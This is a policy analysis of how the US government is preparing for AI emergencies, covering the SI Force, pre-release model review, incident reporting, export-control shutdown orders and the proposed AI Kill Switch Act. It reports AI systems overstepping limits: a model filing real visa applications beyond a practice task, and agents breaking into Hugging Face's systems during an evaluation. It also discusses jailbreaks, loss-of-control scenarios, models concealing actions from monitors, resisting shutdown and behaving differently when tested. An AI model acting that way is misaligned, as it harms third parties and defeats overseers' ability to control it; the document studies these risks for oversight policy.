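President Trump announced the SI Force on October 4, 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the defense department's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) notes that Clayton, a former Wall Street lawyer and financial regulator, has no background in the technology industry.

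Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, points out that no law gives the force powers of its own. Its members do have powers in their regular jobs. For example, Ferguson's commission can investigate a company for deceiving consumers, and Michael's department can decide whose products to buy.

The SI Force made its first demand after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 visa applications. According to Hoefer, the model was supposed to complete a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on the State Department's website. It filed the incomplete applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The SI Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and quickly repair any harm. Its leaders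 warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

Anthropic disclosed the applications in October, five months after the first one. As with other reporting deadlines, the effect of "immediately" depends on whether time is counted from the event or from its discovery. The demand carries no penalty, so a company that ignored it would mainly risk displeasing officials who have other powers over it.

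*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle advanced AI. Counting from that meeting, the period ends on February 12, 2027. The members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, but they did not discuss new laws or rules. *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (STL.News, 2026), citing Reuters, adds that the force will examine how companies now report AI incidents and how the government could respond better with its existing powers.

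Michael left the meeting with the job of building a channel for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. This covers much more than the control incidents in the federal practices published the next day. Jailbreaks alone could overwhelm the channel, since users of popular chatbots try them constantly. Michael's staff will have to decide which ones matter, who takes reports at night, and whether prosecutors may use what a company tells them.

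The latest known step is a meeting on December 3 with six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI. CNA reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to announce a process for checking that their models do not enter other systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review their compliance. These measures could prevent some emergencies, but the announced milestones did not include a date for Michael's channel.

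### Executive Order 14409

The government's other main preparation is the voluntary review of models before their release, under the framework that the White House has kept secret. The review comes from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". Officials measure the model's hacking abilities against classified benchmarks, and the NSA's director decides, after consulting CISA and White House officials, whether it meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted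 partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that companies running critical infrastructure can find and fix weaknesses early.

The order rules out using any of this to create a compulsory license, but Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* disputes that the process is voluntary in practice. The review period is 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. David Sacks, a former White House adviser quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), called the change a "game changer" because companies could fit the review around their other preparations. He also expected the review to apply only to a meaningful jump in cyber abilities, not to each new version of a model.

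The process partly overlaps with CAISI's work. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, already tested models that five large developers submitted voluntarily. Under the new order, an intelligence agency now decides which models are dangerous enough for special treatment.

Other parts of the order are about defense. CISA had 30 days to issue directives protecting federal networks and to help local governments, rural hospitals and small banks get better security tools. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) questions whether funding is available, because the order relies on existing budgets and the Treasury had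 not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would become a target for attackers.

The review process would help in an emergency if officials had already tested the model involved, because they would know how well it can break into systems and would have contacts at the developer. But the benchmarks measure only cyber abilities, so they would be of little use if a model had helped someone make a pathogen. The 30-day access period also counts back from a planned release, so it could not have applied to one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The order contains no instructions for responding once a model has caused harm.

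### What the government has rehearsed

CISA started practicing for AI incidents in 2024 through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with technology companies and other governments. In June of that year, more than 50 specialists spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through a simulated attack on an AI system. In September, participants in a second exercise dealt with an attack in the financial sector at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, which supplies training data.

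The collaborative used both exercises to write its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA published in January 2025 with contributions from about 150 specialists. It has checklists of what a company should tell CISA about an incident, such as which systems it affects and how the attackers got in. CISA then checks the information, combines it with other reports and passes warnings to those who need them. Sharing is voluntary, and the playbook explains how a 2015 law protects companies that share.

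The playbook is still useful, and a developer could adapt its checklists in an afternoon. But it essentially treats an AI incident as a threat to the security of an AI system or connected systems. Like an ordinary breach report, its checklists therefore leave little room for the model's own behavior.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) looks for gaps in the federal government's ability to detect, prevent and respond to a powerful AI escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a model's weights, and users getting past a released model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. CISA's exercises prepared people mainly for cases like the theft, in which responders have to find and remove an intruder.

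In RAND's 2025 study of loss of control, Somani and colleagues found that detection depended mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking, and that models may behave differently when tested. Governments had no common view of which warning signs matter, and developers' safety policies did not clearly define when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warned that firewalls and malware scanners may not contain an AI that gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices. They recommended regular drills for developers and suggested that governments consider compulsory reporting and track computing resources.

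In the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI took nine days to recognize its own agents, which supports the study's concern about detection. Since then, the federal practices have provided the kind of shared definition the researchers wanted, at least for control incidents. There is still no threshold for an emergency, which makes it hard to run a convincing government drill, because participants first have to agree on whether the situation warrants calling them in.

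### A discovery in cryptography

A case from late 2026 shows how the agencies work when a developer brings them a problem that the agencies understand well. On December 2, the NSA announced that several AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries that weaken some of the encryption now in use. Anthropic had published theoretical work on attacking a newer type of encryption two days earlier, but a US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned something else. The official would not name the companies, according to the Journal story, which Hindustan Times carried as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

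Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, an article for The Record, report that the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. It also told them to find and remove several methods the government had not approved. For systems that could not move yet, the NSA suggested larger versions of established algorithms as a stopgap. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that Amazon, Google, OpenAI and other companies supported the effort.

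The NSA described a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. On the same day, it also said in a joint statement with CISA and the National Cyber Director's office that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* quotes Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, who argues that the statements address different questions. Encryption may be safe today, but spies are already storing encrypted messages to read once they can, so a secret that has to last 20 years is at risk now. This explanation is reasonable, and the agencies could have included it in both statements.

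The case supports trusting the NSA with this kind of problem. Companies were willing to tell it about their discoveries, its experts could judge them, and it gave out usable advice without publishing the weaknesses. But the case did not test every part of the system that a control incident would. Nobody had to halt a running agent or find a victim within the hour, and the NSA has worked on cryptography since its founding.

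### One emergency, step by step

Suppose that at 2:00 on a Saturday morning, a developer discovers that its agents have entered the networks of a hospital group and a regional power company. It stops every agent on its own machines, but it cannot reach the others, which are still running on servers they rented in two foreign countries.

| Step | Who could act | Published procedure, as of early December 2026 |
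|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer calls the government | CAISSI, NSA, CISA or FBI | Partial: the October practices name CAISSI and the NSA's center as voluntary contacts |
| 2. Officials judge how severe it is | CISA or the SI Force | **None** for control incidents; a scale for cyber incidents |
| 3. One body takes charge | Any of the six | **None** for AI emergencies |
| 4. Testers work out what the agents can do | CAISSI and NSA | **None** for a model already causing harm |
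| 5. Responders warn and help the victims | CISA and FBI | Yes, from ordinary cyber incidents |
| 6. Someone stops the agents abroad | Hosting companies, foreign police, FBI | Partial: methods for seizing servers, **none** for a model that may copy itself |
| 7. Officials inform Congress, allies and the public | White House and agencies | **None** specific to AI |
| 8. Someone decides that work may resume | The developer | **None** for the government |

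The developer's first problem is that it has too many offices to call. The October practices name two, CISA has a round-the-clock operations center, and the FBI takes reports of computer crime. If the agents are entering a new network every 30 minutes, they could enter four more while the developer spends two hours explaining the same facts to four offices. A single number to call would solve much of this, provided that whoever answers passes the report to the other offices.

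At the second step, officials could borrow the government's zero-to-five scale for cyberattacks. An incident at level three or above counts as significant and brings the agencies together. But the scale rates incidents by their likely effect on areas such as public health, national security and the economy. Agents that have entered a power company and so far only looked around might rate below three, even though nobody can predict where they will go next. A scale for agents should also measure how fast they are spreading and whether anyone can stop them.

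The closest precedent for the third step is a 2016 presidential directive on cyber incidents. It put the FBI in charge of investigating the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security in charge of helping victims (a job CISA now does), and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in charge of intelligence support. In this emergency, the FBI would have no outside attacker to investigate, though it might investigate the company that called for help. The directive also gives no role to people who understand the AI model, such as CAISI's testers or the developer's alignment researchers.

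Stopping the agents running on servers abroad would depend heavily on cooperation. The quickest way is probably for the developer to ask the hosting companies to switch off the servers, which doesn't require any government involvement. If a host refuses or doesn't answer, the FBI would have to ask that country's police for help. The FBI can do more itself within the United States. In 2021, a court let it delete malicious code from hundreds of private computers whose owners had not removed it. Whether the government could also order the developer to withdraw the model from its customers is a separate legal question.

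Congress might learn about the emergency from the news. A proposed AI Incident Reporting Act, which De Mooy mentions, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders after receiving a report of a serious incident. Finally, the developer would restart when its own leaders were satisfied, as OpenAI did after its September pause.

### Should security agencies lead?

The strongest reason to put the NSA or the FBI in charge is that they have intelligence developers lack. A developer can't tell from its own logs whether a foreign intelligence service has just obtained a copy of its model. In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that Chinese companies were running industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. That warning drew on information from agencies that monitor foreign hackers. These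 agencies also have classified networks for discussing what they find.

National security agencies also have staff on duty at night. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one desk around the clock takes at least 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, or about six allowing for holidays and illness. If each person costs $250,000 a year with overheads, two such desks would cost $3 million a year, or 30 percent of CAISSI's budget. The NSA, the FBI and CISA already fund watch centers, and adding an on-call AI specialist to one would cost much less.

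Secrecy is the most familiar objection. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, argues that an intelligence agency should not use a classified standard to decide which models are dangerous. The order requires no unclassified reports to Congress and gives no role to the government's auditors. She compares this unfavorably with areas such as drug approval. In an emergency, secrecy could also cause direct harm. If the NSA classified the method that AI agents were using to break into hospital networks, the next hospital might not learn what to block. The cryptography case shows that the agency can publish advice while withholding the details, but outsiders could not judge how serious the discoveries were.

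Security agencies are also customers. Three days after the June order, Trump issued a memorandum telling the national security agencies to make the best frontier models widely available to their staff. An agency that relies on a model to analyze intelligence will be slower to recommend switching it off, and one that uses it to find flaws in foreign systems may prefer to keep some of its abilities secret. Companies also have reason to worry about grudges at the defense department, where an under secretary is now designing the channel for reporting incidents. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in 2026, which barred defense contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued.

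The agencies' investigative methods may be the deepest problem. People who track spies and criminals ask who is behind an intrusion and what they want, but in a control incident nobody directed the act, so an investigator trained to look for an enemy could wrongly blame one. When Hugging Face discovered an AI agent in its systems in July, it didn't know for a week whose it was. If the victim had been a military contractor, an analyst might well have suspected a foreign government first, and that mistake could be more dangerous than the intrusion.

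These objections apply much more to intelligence agencies leading the response than to their taking part in it. CISA would be a better leader in most AI emergencies, because victims need warnings and help whether or not there is an attacker, and CISA routinely advises people without clearances. The NSA could check for signs of foreign involvement from the first hour, while CAISI and the developer worked on the model. If the evidence showed that a foreign intelligence service had stolen the weights, the FBI could take over the investigation while CISA continued to help the victims. Responders wouldn't have to know the cause before deciding who was in charge.

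CISA lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025 and has little experience with frontier models. Putting it in charge without more staff and reliable access to CAISI's expertise would leave the NSA running the response anyway, but less openly.

### A fusion center for AI threats

In June, the government made Anthropic take down two models for more than two weeks. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Rebecca Hersman (2026), a former head of the defense department's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, calls what followed a "pickup game". She says officials and the company made up the rules as they went because they had no agreed facts and no routine for working together. She wants to build the connection between companies and intelligence agencies before it is needed.

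She proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, a permanent body in which government and company staff with security clearances would share classified information with each other. Intelligence agencies would tell developers how hostile groups are trying to misuse models, so that developers could design safeguards against real methods. Developers would report suspicious behavior by users, after removing unnecessary personal details. The center would also run classified tests and prepare for crises.

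Hersman would prioritize chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Cyberattacks are common and companies already have places to share information about them, whereas biological misuse is rare and the relevant intelligence is highly classified. She cites a 2025 benchmark on which a model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, but notes that it measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. In her view, bodies such as CAISSI and the Frontier Model Forum can't fill the gap because they lack the legal authority, the classified computer systems and enough people with high clearances.

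The proposal is convincing for that kind of misuse. If a user asks a model a series of odd questions about a virus, the developer may assume the user is a student, while the intelligence agencies may know the person as a member of a weapons program, and neither can recognize the danger alone. The center would help less with control incidents, where the crucial evidence is in the developer's logs and little of it is classified. It could still provide the single phone number and the trusted contacts that were missing in the step-by-step case.

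An AI fusion center could repeat the failures of earlier ones. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States set up dozens of fusion centers to share information about terrorism. In 2012, a bipartisan Senate investigation found that much of their reporting was late, of poor quality or unrelated to terrorism, and that some of it endangered civil liberties. Hersman asks for strong civil liberty protections. A narrow mission would help too, because staff with a broad mission and few real threats to report will tend to report something else. An AI center would also have access to information about what people privately ask chatbots, so it should have an outside inspector who can see which users' data the companies handed over and why.

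### Britain, China and a channel between rivals

Britain divides the work more clearly. AISI, part of the science ministry, tests models, while the National Cyber Security Centre, the public-facing arm of the intelligence agency GCHQ, handles serious cyberattacks. This arrangement keeps testing separate from intelligence work and gives AISI a much bigger budget than CAISI's. In a national emergency, one ministry normally takes the lead, and ministers and officials meet in the Cabinet Office's briefing rooms, known as COBR. The choice of lead ministry may still be unclear, since AI agents loose in a hospital network could concern the health ministry as much as the science ministry.

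The two countries already cooperate on cyber threats. In June 2026, the NSA published a joint call to action on AI from the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber agencies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). But Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the secret American framework stops companies from sharing covered models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI's testers might not see a dangerous model until after it had caused an emergency in Britain.

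China relies more on compulsion. Under rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have to report serious cyber incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four. Officials wrote these rules for ordinary cyber incidents, but the rules would presumably cover an AI agent that disrupted a network. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for early-warning and emergency-response systems for AI. A one-hour deadline brings in the authorities quickly, but a company can report little more than symptoms in that time. Outsiders have few ways to check how well the system works.

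An American AI agent that entered a Chinese power company's systems would look to Beijing like an American attack. On September 25, 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Axios reported that the American side called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement a day later called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

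If an American company's runaway AI agents broke into Chinese networks, an American official could tell Beijing what had happened, but a government carrying out a real attack would give the same explanation. To be believed, the United States would have to offer something an attacker would not, such as the addresses of the servers the agents were using and the means to shut them out. Officials would need to agree in advance on what they may hand over, since logs could reveal how the model works or what flaws it exploited.

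An emergency channel between governments also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon over the Atlantic, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel for AI emergencies will be more useful if technical staff on both sides test it every month with a harmless message, so that an unexpected call does not itself cause alarm.

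## Government power to order a model restricted or shut down

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department that led it to switch off two new models for every customer within hours. It had just released one, Claude Fable 5, to the public, and it offered the other, Claude Mythos 5, only to selected organizations because of the model's hacking abilities. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in the Lawfare article *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first time the government had used export controls to limit access to an AI model. Congress did not write those controls with AI emergencies in mind, and it has not yet passed a law meant for such emergencies.

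### The order of June 12

The letter required a license before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom Anthropic might have needed to fix the problem that concerned the government. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it blocked all users from both models. Its older models remained available.

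The trigger was a jailbreak of Fable 5, which the two sides described very differently. According to David Sacks, the former White House adviser, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that could help make a cyber weapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused.

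In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government's letter contained no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The technique had turned up a few minor, known flaws, and Anthropic found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak.

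In July, lawmakers questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied acting on a phone call and said the letter reflected the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, because the law did not require it. Without a published evaluation, outsiders can't tell which account of the jailbreak is right.

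Anthropic wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." It objected more specifically to the standard, arguing that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so no developer could release anything if one were enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. This argument is persuasive if the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic claimed, but if Sacks was right, the government had found something worse and had first asked for a fix.

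*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, a law firm blog post by Loveless, sets out the case for acting first. Officials who believe a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities can stop access immediately and judge the technical merits later. That is sensible for a day or two, but in June the merits were judged in private negotiations, and the first customers to regain access waited two weeks.

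On June 26, Commerce let the "trusted partners" on a list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. About 100 organizations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Commerce withdrew the controls entirely on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. It restored Fable 5 to the general public but Mythos 5 only to vetted US organizations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

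Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’* quotes the terms from the letter that ended the controls. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models. The last promise goes well beyond the jailbreak because it gives officials some influence over models that did not yet exist. Officials obtained it while two of the company's main products were off the market.

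CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI, an Anthropic competitor, had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers." The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises businesses that use these models to consider whether they need to check their own users' nationality.

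### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a license for something it could previously do without one. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used them fairly regularly for chip sales to China, where they usually concern particular buyers who may be involved with weapons of mass destruction. The June letter, by contrast, applied to every foreign national in the world.

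Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, which let lawyers examine its legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in specified countries, including China and Russia. Commerce did not explain what those uses were or why the rule justified restricting someone like a Canadian accountant. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

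US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of a model's weights would probably be a release. But a customer who types a question receives only an answer, not the weights or the code. The Commerce Department has traditionally regarded cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release. Rozenshtein adds that in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, presumably because members thought existing law did not cover it.

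Commerce could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The rules on releases to foreigners in the United States don't cover the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison helps Anthropic but does not settle the matter, because the security agencies warned about distillation in September.

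Rozenshtein discusses a narrower theory that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build hacking tools. This might justify blocking those answers. It would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so a court may never rule on it.

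### Other existing powers

Even if the June order was lawful, an order like it would do little to stop a control incident. An export control keeps foreigners from accessing a model but does not stop an American company from running it. A similar letter to OpenAI during the Hugging Face attack would have shut out its foreign staff but let everyone else continue the test.

| Power | What it allows | Where it fits badly |
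|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Require a license before foreigners receive controlled technology, by private letter if necessary | Remote use may not be an export; the developer can keep running the model |
| Emergency economic powers | Block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after the president declares an emergency | The threat must come largely from abroad; the law exempts "informational materials" |
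| Defense production law | Put defense orders ahead of other customers; allocate materials and services; demand information from companies | Congress wrote it to increase supply, not to stop a product |

The president's emergency economic powers come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis of most US financial sanctions. These powers could help if a foreign intelligence service were running a stolen model on rented servers, because the president could forbid companies to do business with that service. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. The powers would be a poor basis for an order about an American developer's own agents, because those are a domestic threat. A developer could also argue that a model's answers are informational materials, like books and films, which the law bars the president from restricting. A related 2019 order on foreign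 technology would be no better a basis, according to Harvard Law Review, because it was aimed at imports from foreign adversaries.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 would be more useful for helping victims than for stopping agents. The president could use it to make a cloud company serve hospitals' incident responders first, or to obtain technical information from a developer. President Biden used the information power in 2023 to require developers to report on their most powerful models, but President Trump revoked the order in 2025. The act limits the president's ability to control how goods circulate in the civilian market. A government lawyer might still argue that the power to allocate services includes the power to deny them to a dangerous model, but a court could easily find this reading too far from the act's purpose. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it.

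Kessler told the House that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary review in the June executive order. That may encourage companies to cooperate, but the tool he meant has an uncertain legal basis and a narrow effect. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone.

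### The European Commission's power

The European Union has a clearer power. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets it require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw the model or recall it. The Commission may first evaluate the model, and the provider must give it access. It can also open a dialogue with the provider and accept binding commitments instead of ordering these measures.

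The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. In urgent cases, the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterwards. It can fine a provider that refuses to comply, and the provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The legal test is fairly loose, since the Commission only has to consider the measure "necessary and appropriate". Still, Anthropic would have had a published law to argue about, a right to know the grounds for the decision and a right to appeal to a court.

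An EU order would also be easier to confine to its target, because a developer can estimate a user's location from an internet address but has no simple way to establish nationality. In 2023, after Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT under privacy law, OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks while people elsewhere kept using it.

But the power to restrict models on the market does little to control a model that is not on the market. OpenAI could have withdrawn every product from Europe without stopping the research model that helped attack Hugging Face. So far the Commission has sent developers requests for information, which are better suited to preparing a careful regulatory decision than to responding to an emergency within an hour.

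### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would give the US government a power written specifically for AI. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach. The sponsors' draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated July 13, eight days before the announcement. Moran had also introduced a bill on incident reporting in late June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). This timing doesn't support the concerns, relayed in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

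The draft covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions annually.

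Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving dependent services to a backup. These closely resemble the deployment corrections that O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023. A supporter quoted in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, argues that no current law guarantees that the largest developers can shut their systems down.

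The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The secretary would first have to determine that one of four things had happened outside structured testing:

- someone or something sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in economic damage
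- the system concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the draft calls a loss-of-control scenario

The second trigger is strict, and the last two are very broad. An agent that leaves one action out of its log has arguably concealed it from a monitor, and almost any control incident involves a goal nobody intended. The requirement that orders be proportionate would therefore have to prevent officials from shutting down a widely used model over a minor incident.

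The draft might not have applied to either of the cases that made people want it. The June jailbreak met none of the four triggers, because nobody had reported serious harm and the model had not escaped anyone's control. The attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation, and the draft excludes structured testing. The government could argue that testing stops being "structured" once agents are inside another company's servers, but it would still have trouble applying the draft to the research model, which OpenAI had not offered to anyone. Extending the bill to training and internal use would cover such models, but it would also let the government issue orders over many more ordinary research failures.

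After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and logs, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. CISA would verify compliance, and the secretary would report to Congress. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it. The draft sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for the order.

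A developer that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. One with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in more than twice that a day, so paying the fine might be cheaper than withdrawing its main model. The department could also refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to enforce the order.

The U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on July 23. There is no sign of a vote since. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

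### Whether to define the power in advance

The argument for such a law is that harm from AI can spread within hours and orders that officials improvise in a crisis are slow or arbitrary, so Congress should decide beforehand what triggers an order and how it is reviewed.

The events of July 19 support the first step, because a delay of a few hours let OpenAI's agents do much of their damage to the company's own systems.

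The evidence for the second is weaker. The June order took effect within hours, about as fast as any statute could achieve, although correcting it was slow. The order was also arguably arbitrary, because the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. In a control incident, though, improvising would probably be slow, because no existing US power clearly applies and lawyers would be looking for one while the agents were still active.

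The third step holds only if developers would refuse to stop without an order, which the argument doesn't address. In the incidents of 2026, developers and testers generally halted their agents once they understood what was happening, and most of the delay came before then. An order can't make anyone notice an intrusion sooner, but it matters when a developer disputes the danger, as Anthropic did in June, or hesitates because stopping is expensive. These cases may be rare, but they could also be the worst ones, because a company racing its competitors is most likely to hesitate over its most capable model.

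Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use the bill immediately against an intrusion. He also expects companies to treat the legal minimum as sufficient and stop competing on safety. His first point is a good reason to pair any such power with staff who can assess an incident at any hour. His second is less convincing for this bill, because developers need a tested shutdown mechanism anyway, and a legal minimum doesn't prevent them from building a better one.

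### A brake for the worst case

In *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (The Hill, 2026), Wasinger and Yang argue that the SI Force should plan for incidents that could threaten human extinction. Wasinger worked on Trump's 2016 transition team, and Yang is a former political prisoner in China. They prefer a single well-guarded emergency brake to thousands of detailed rules.

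The proposed system would begin with early warning, based on compulsory incident reports, independent monitoring and rewards for whistleblowers. The government could then halt dangerous computing inside the United States. Data centers have backup generators, so cutting the power supply would not be enough. Operators would have to be able to shut down their own equipment. Chips would also have features that let officials verify their location and disable them. Finally, an international "firewall" would cut American networks off from a dangerous AI operation abroad.

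Wasinger and Yang would allow a shutdown order only if an independent party verifies an imminent existential threat and there is no safer alternative. The order would have to be narrow and protect essential services. The law would have to set the triggers in advance, allow rapid independent authorization, require courts and Congress to review the order afterwards, and make the order expire automatically. Engineers would also have to test the shutdown mechanism before anyone needs it.

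These conditions are stricter than the Kill Switch Act's in almost every respect. They would make misuse harder, but they would also have ruled out an order in every incident of 2026. Agents spreading through a hospital group's network would be an AI emergency without threatening humanity, so the government would still need a lesser power to respond to it. The article also does not name the independent body that would verify the threat. If that body needed two days to verify a threat that unfolds in hours, the order would come too late. If it had to decide in 20 minutes, it would depend heavily on what officials told it.

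### Abuse, false alarms and models out of reach

Events in June gave some reason to fear abuse. The defense department had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, though a judge later paused the label. When Commerce sent its letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated. None of this proves that officials acted out of spite, and Kessler's account of a risk evaluation may be accurate. But the government had already punished the company once that year, and because it published no reasons for the order, it could not show that it wasn't doing so again.

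Companies could also abuse the process for commercial gain. If reporting a flaw in a competitor's model can trigger a shutdown, some companies will look harder for flaws in their competitors' models than in their own. Officials should still accept such reports, because competitors are well placed to find real flaws. But officials could require the reporting company to disclose its interests, and test the claim on several developers' models before acting against one.

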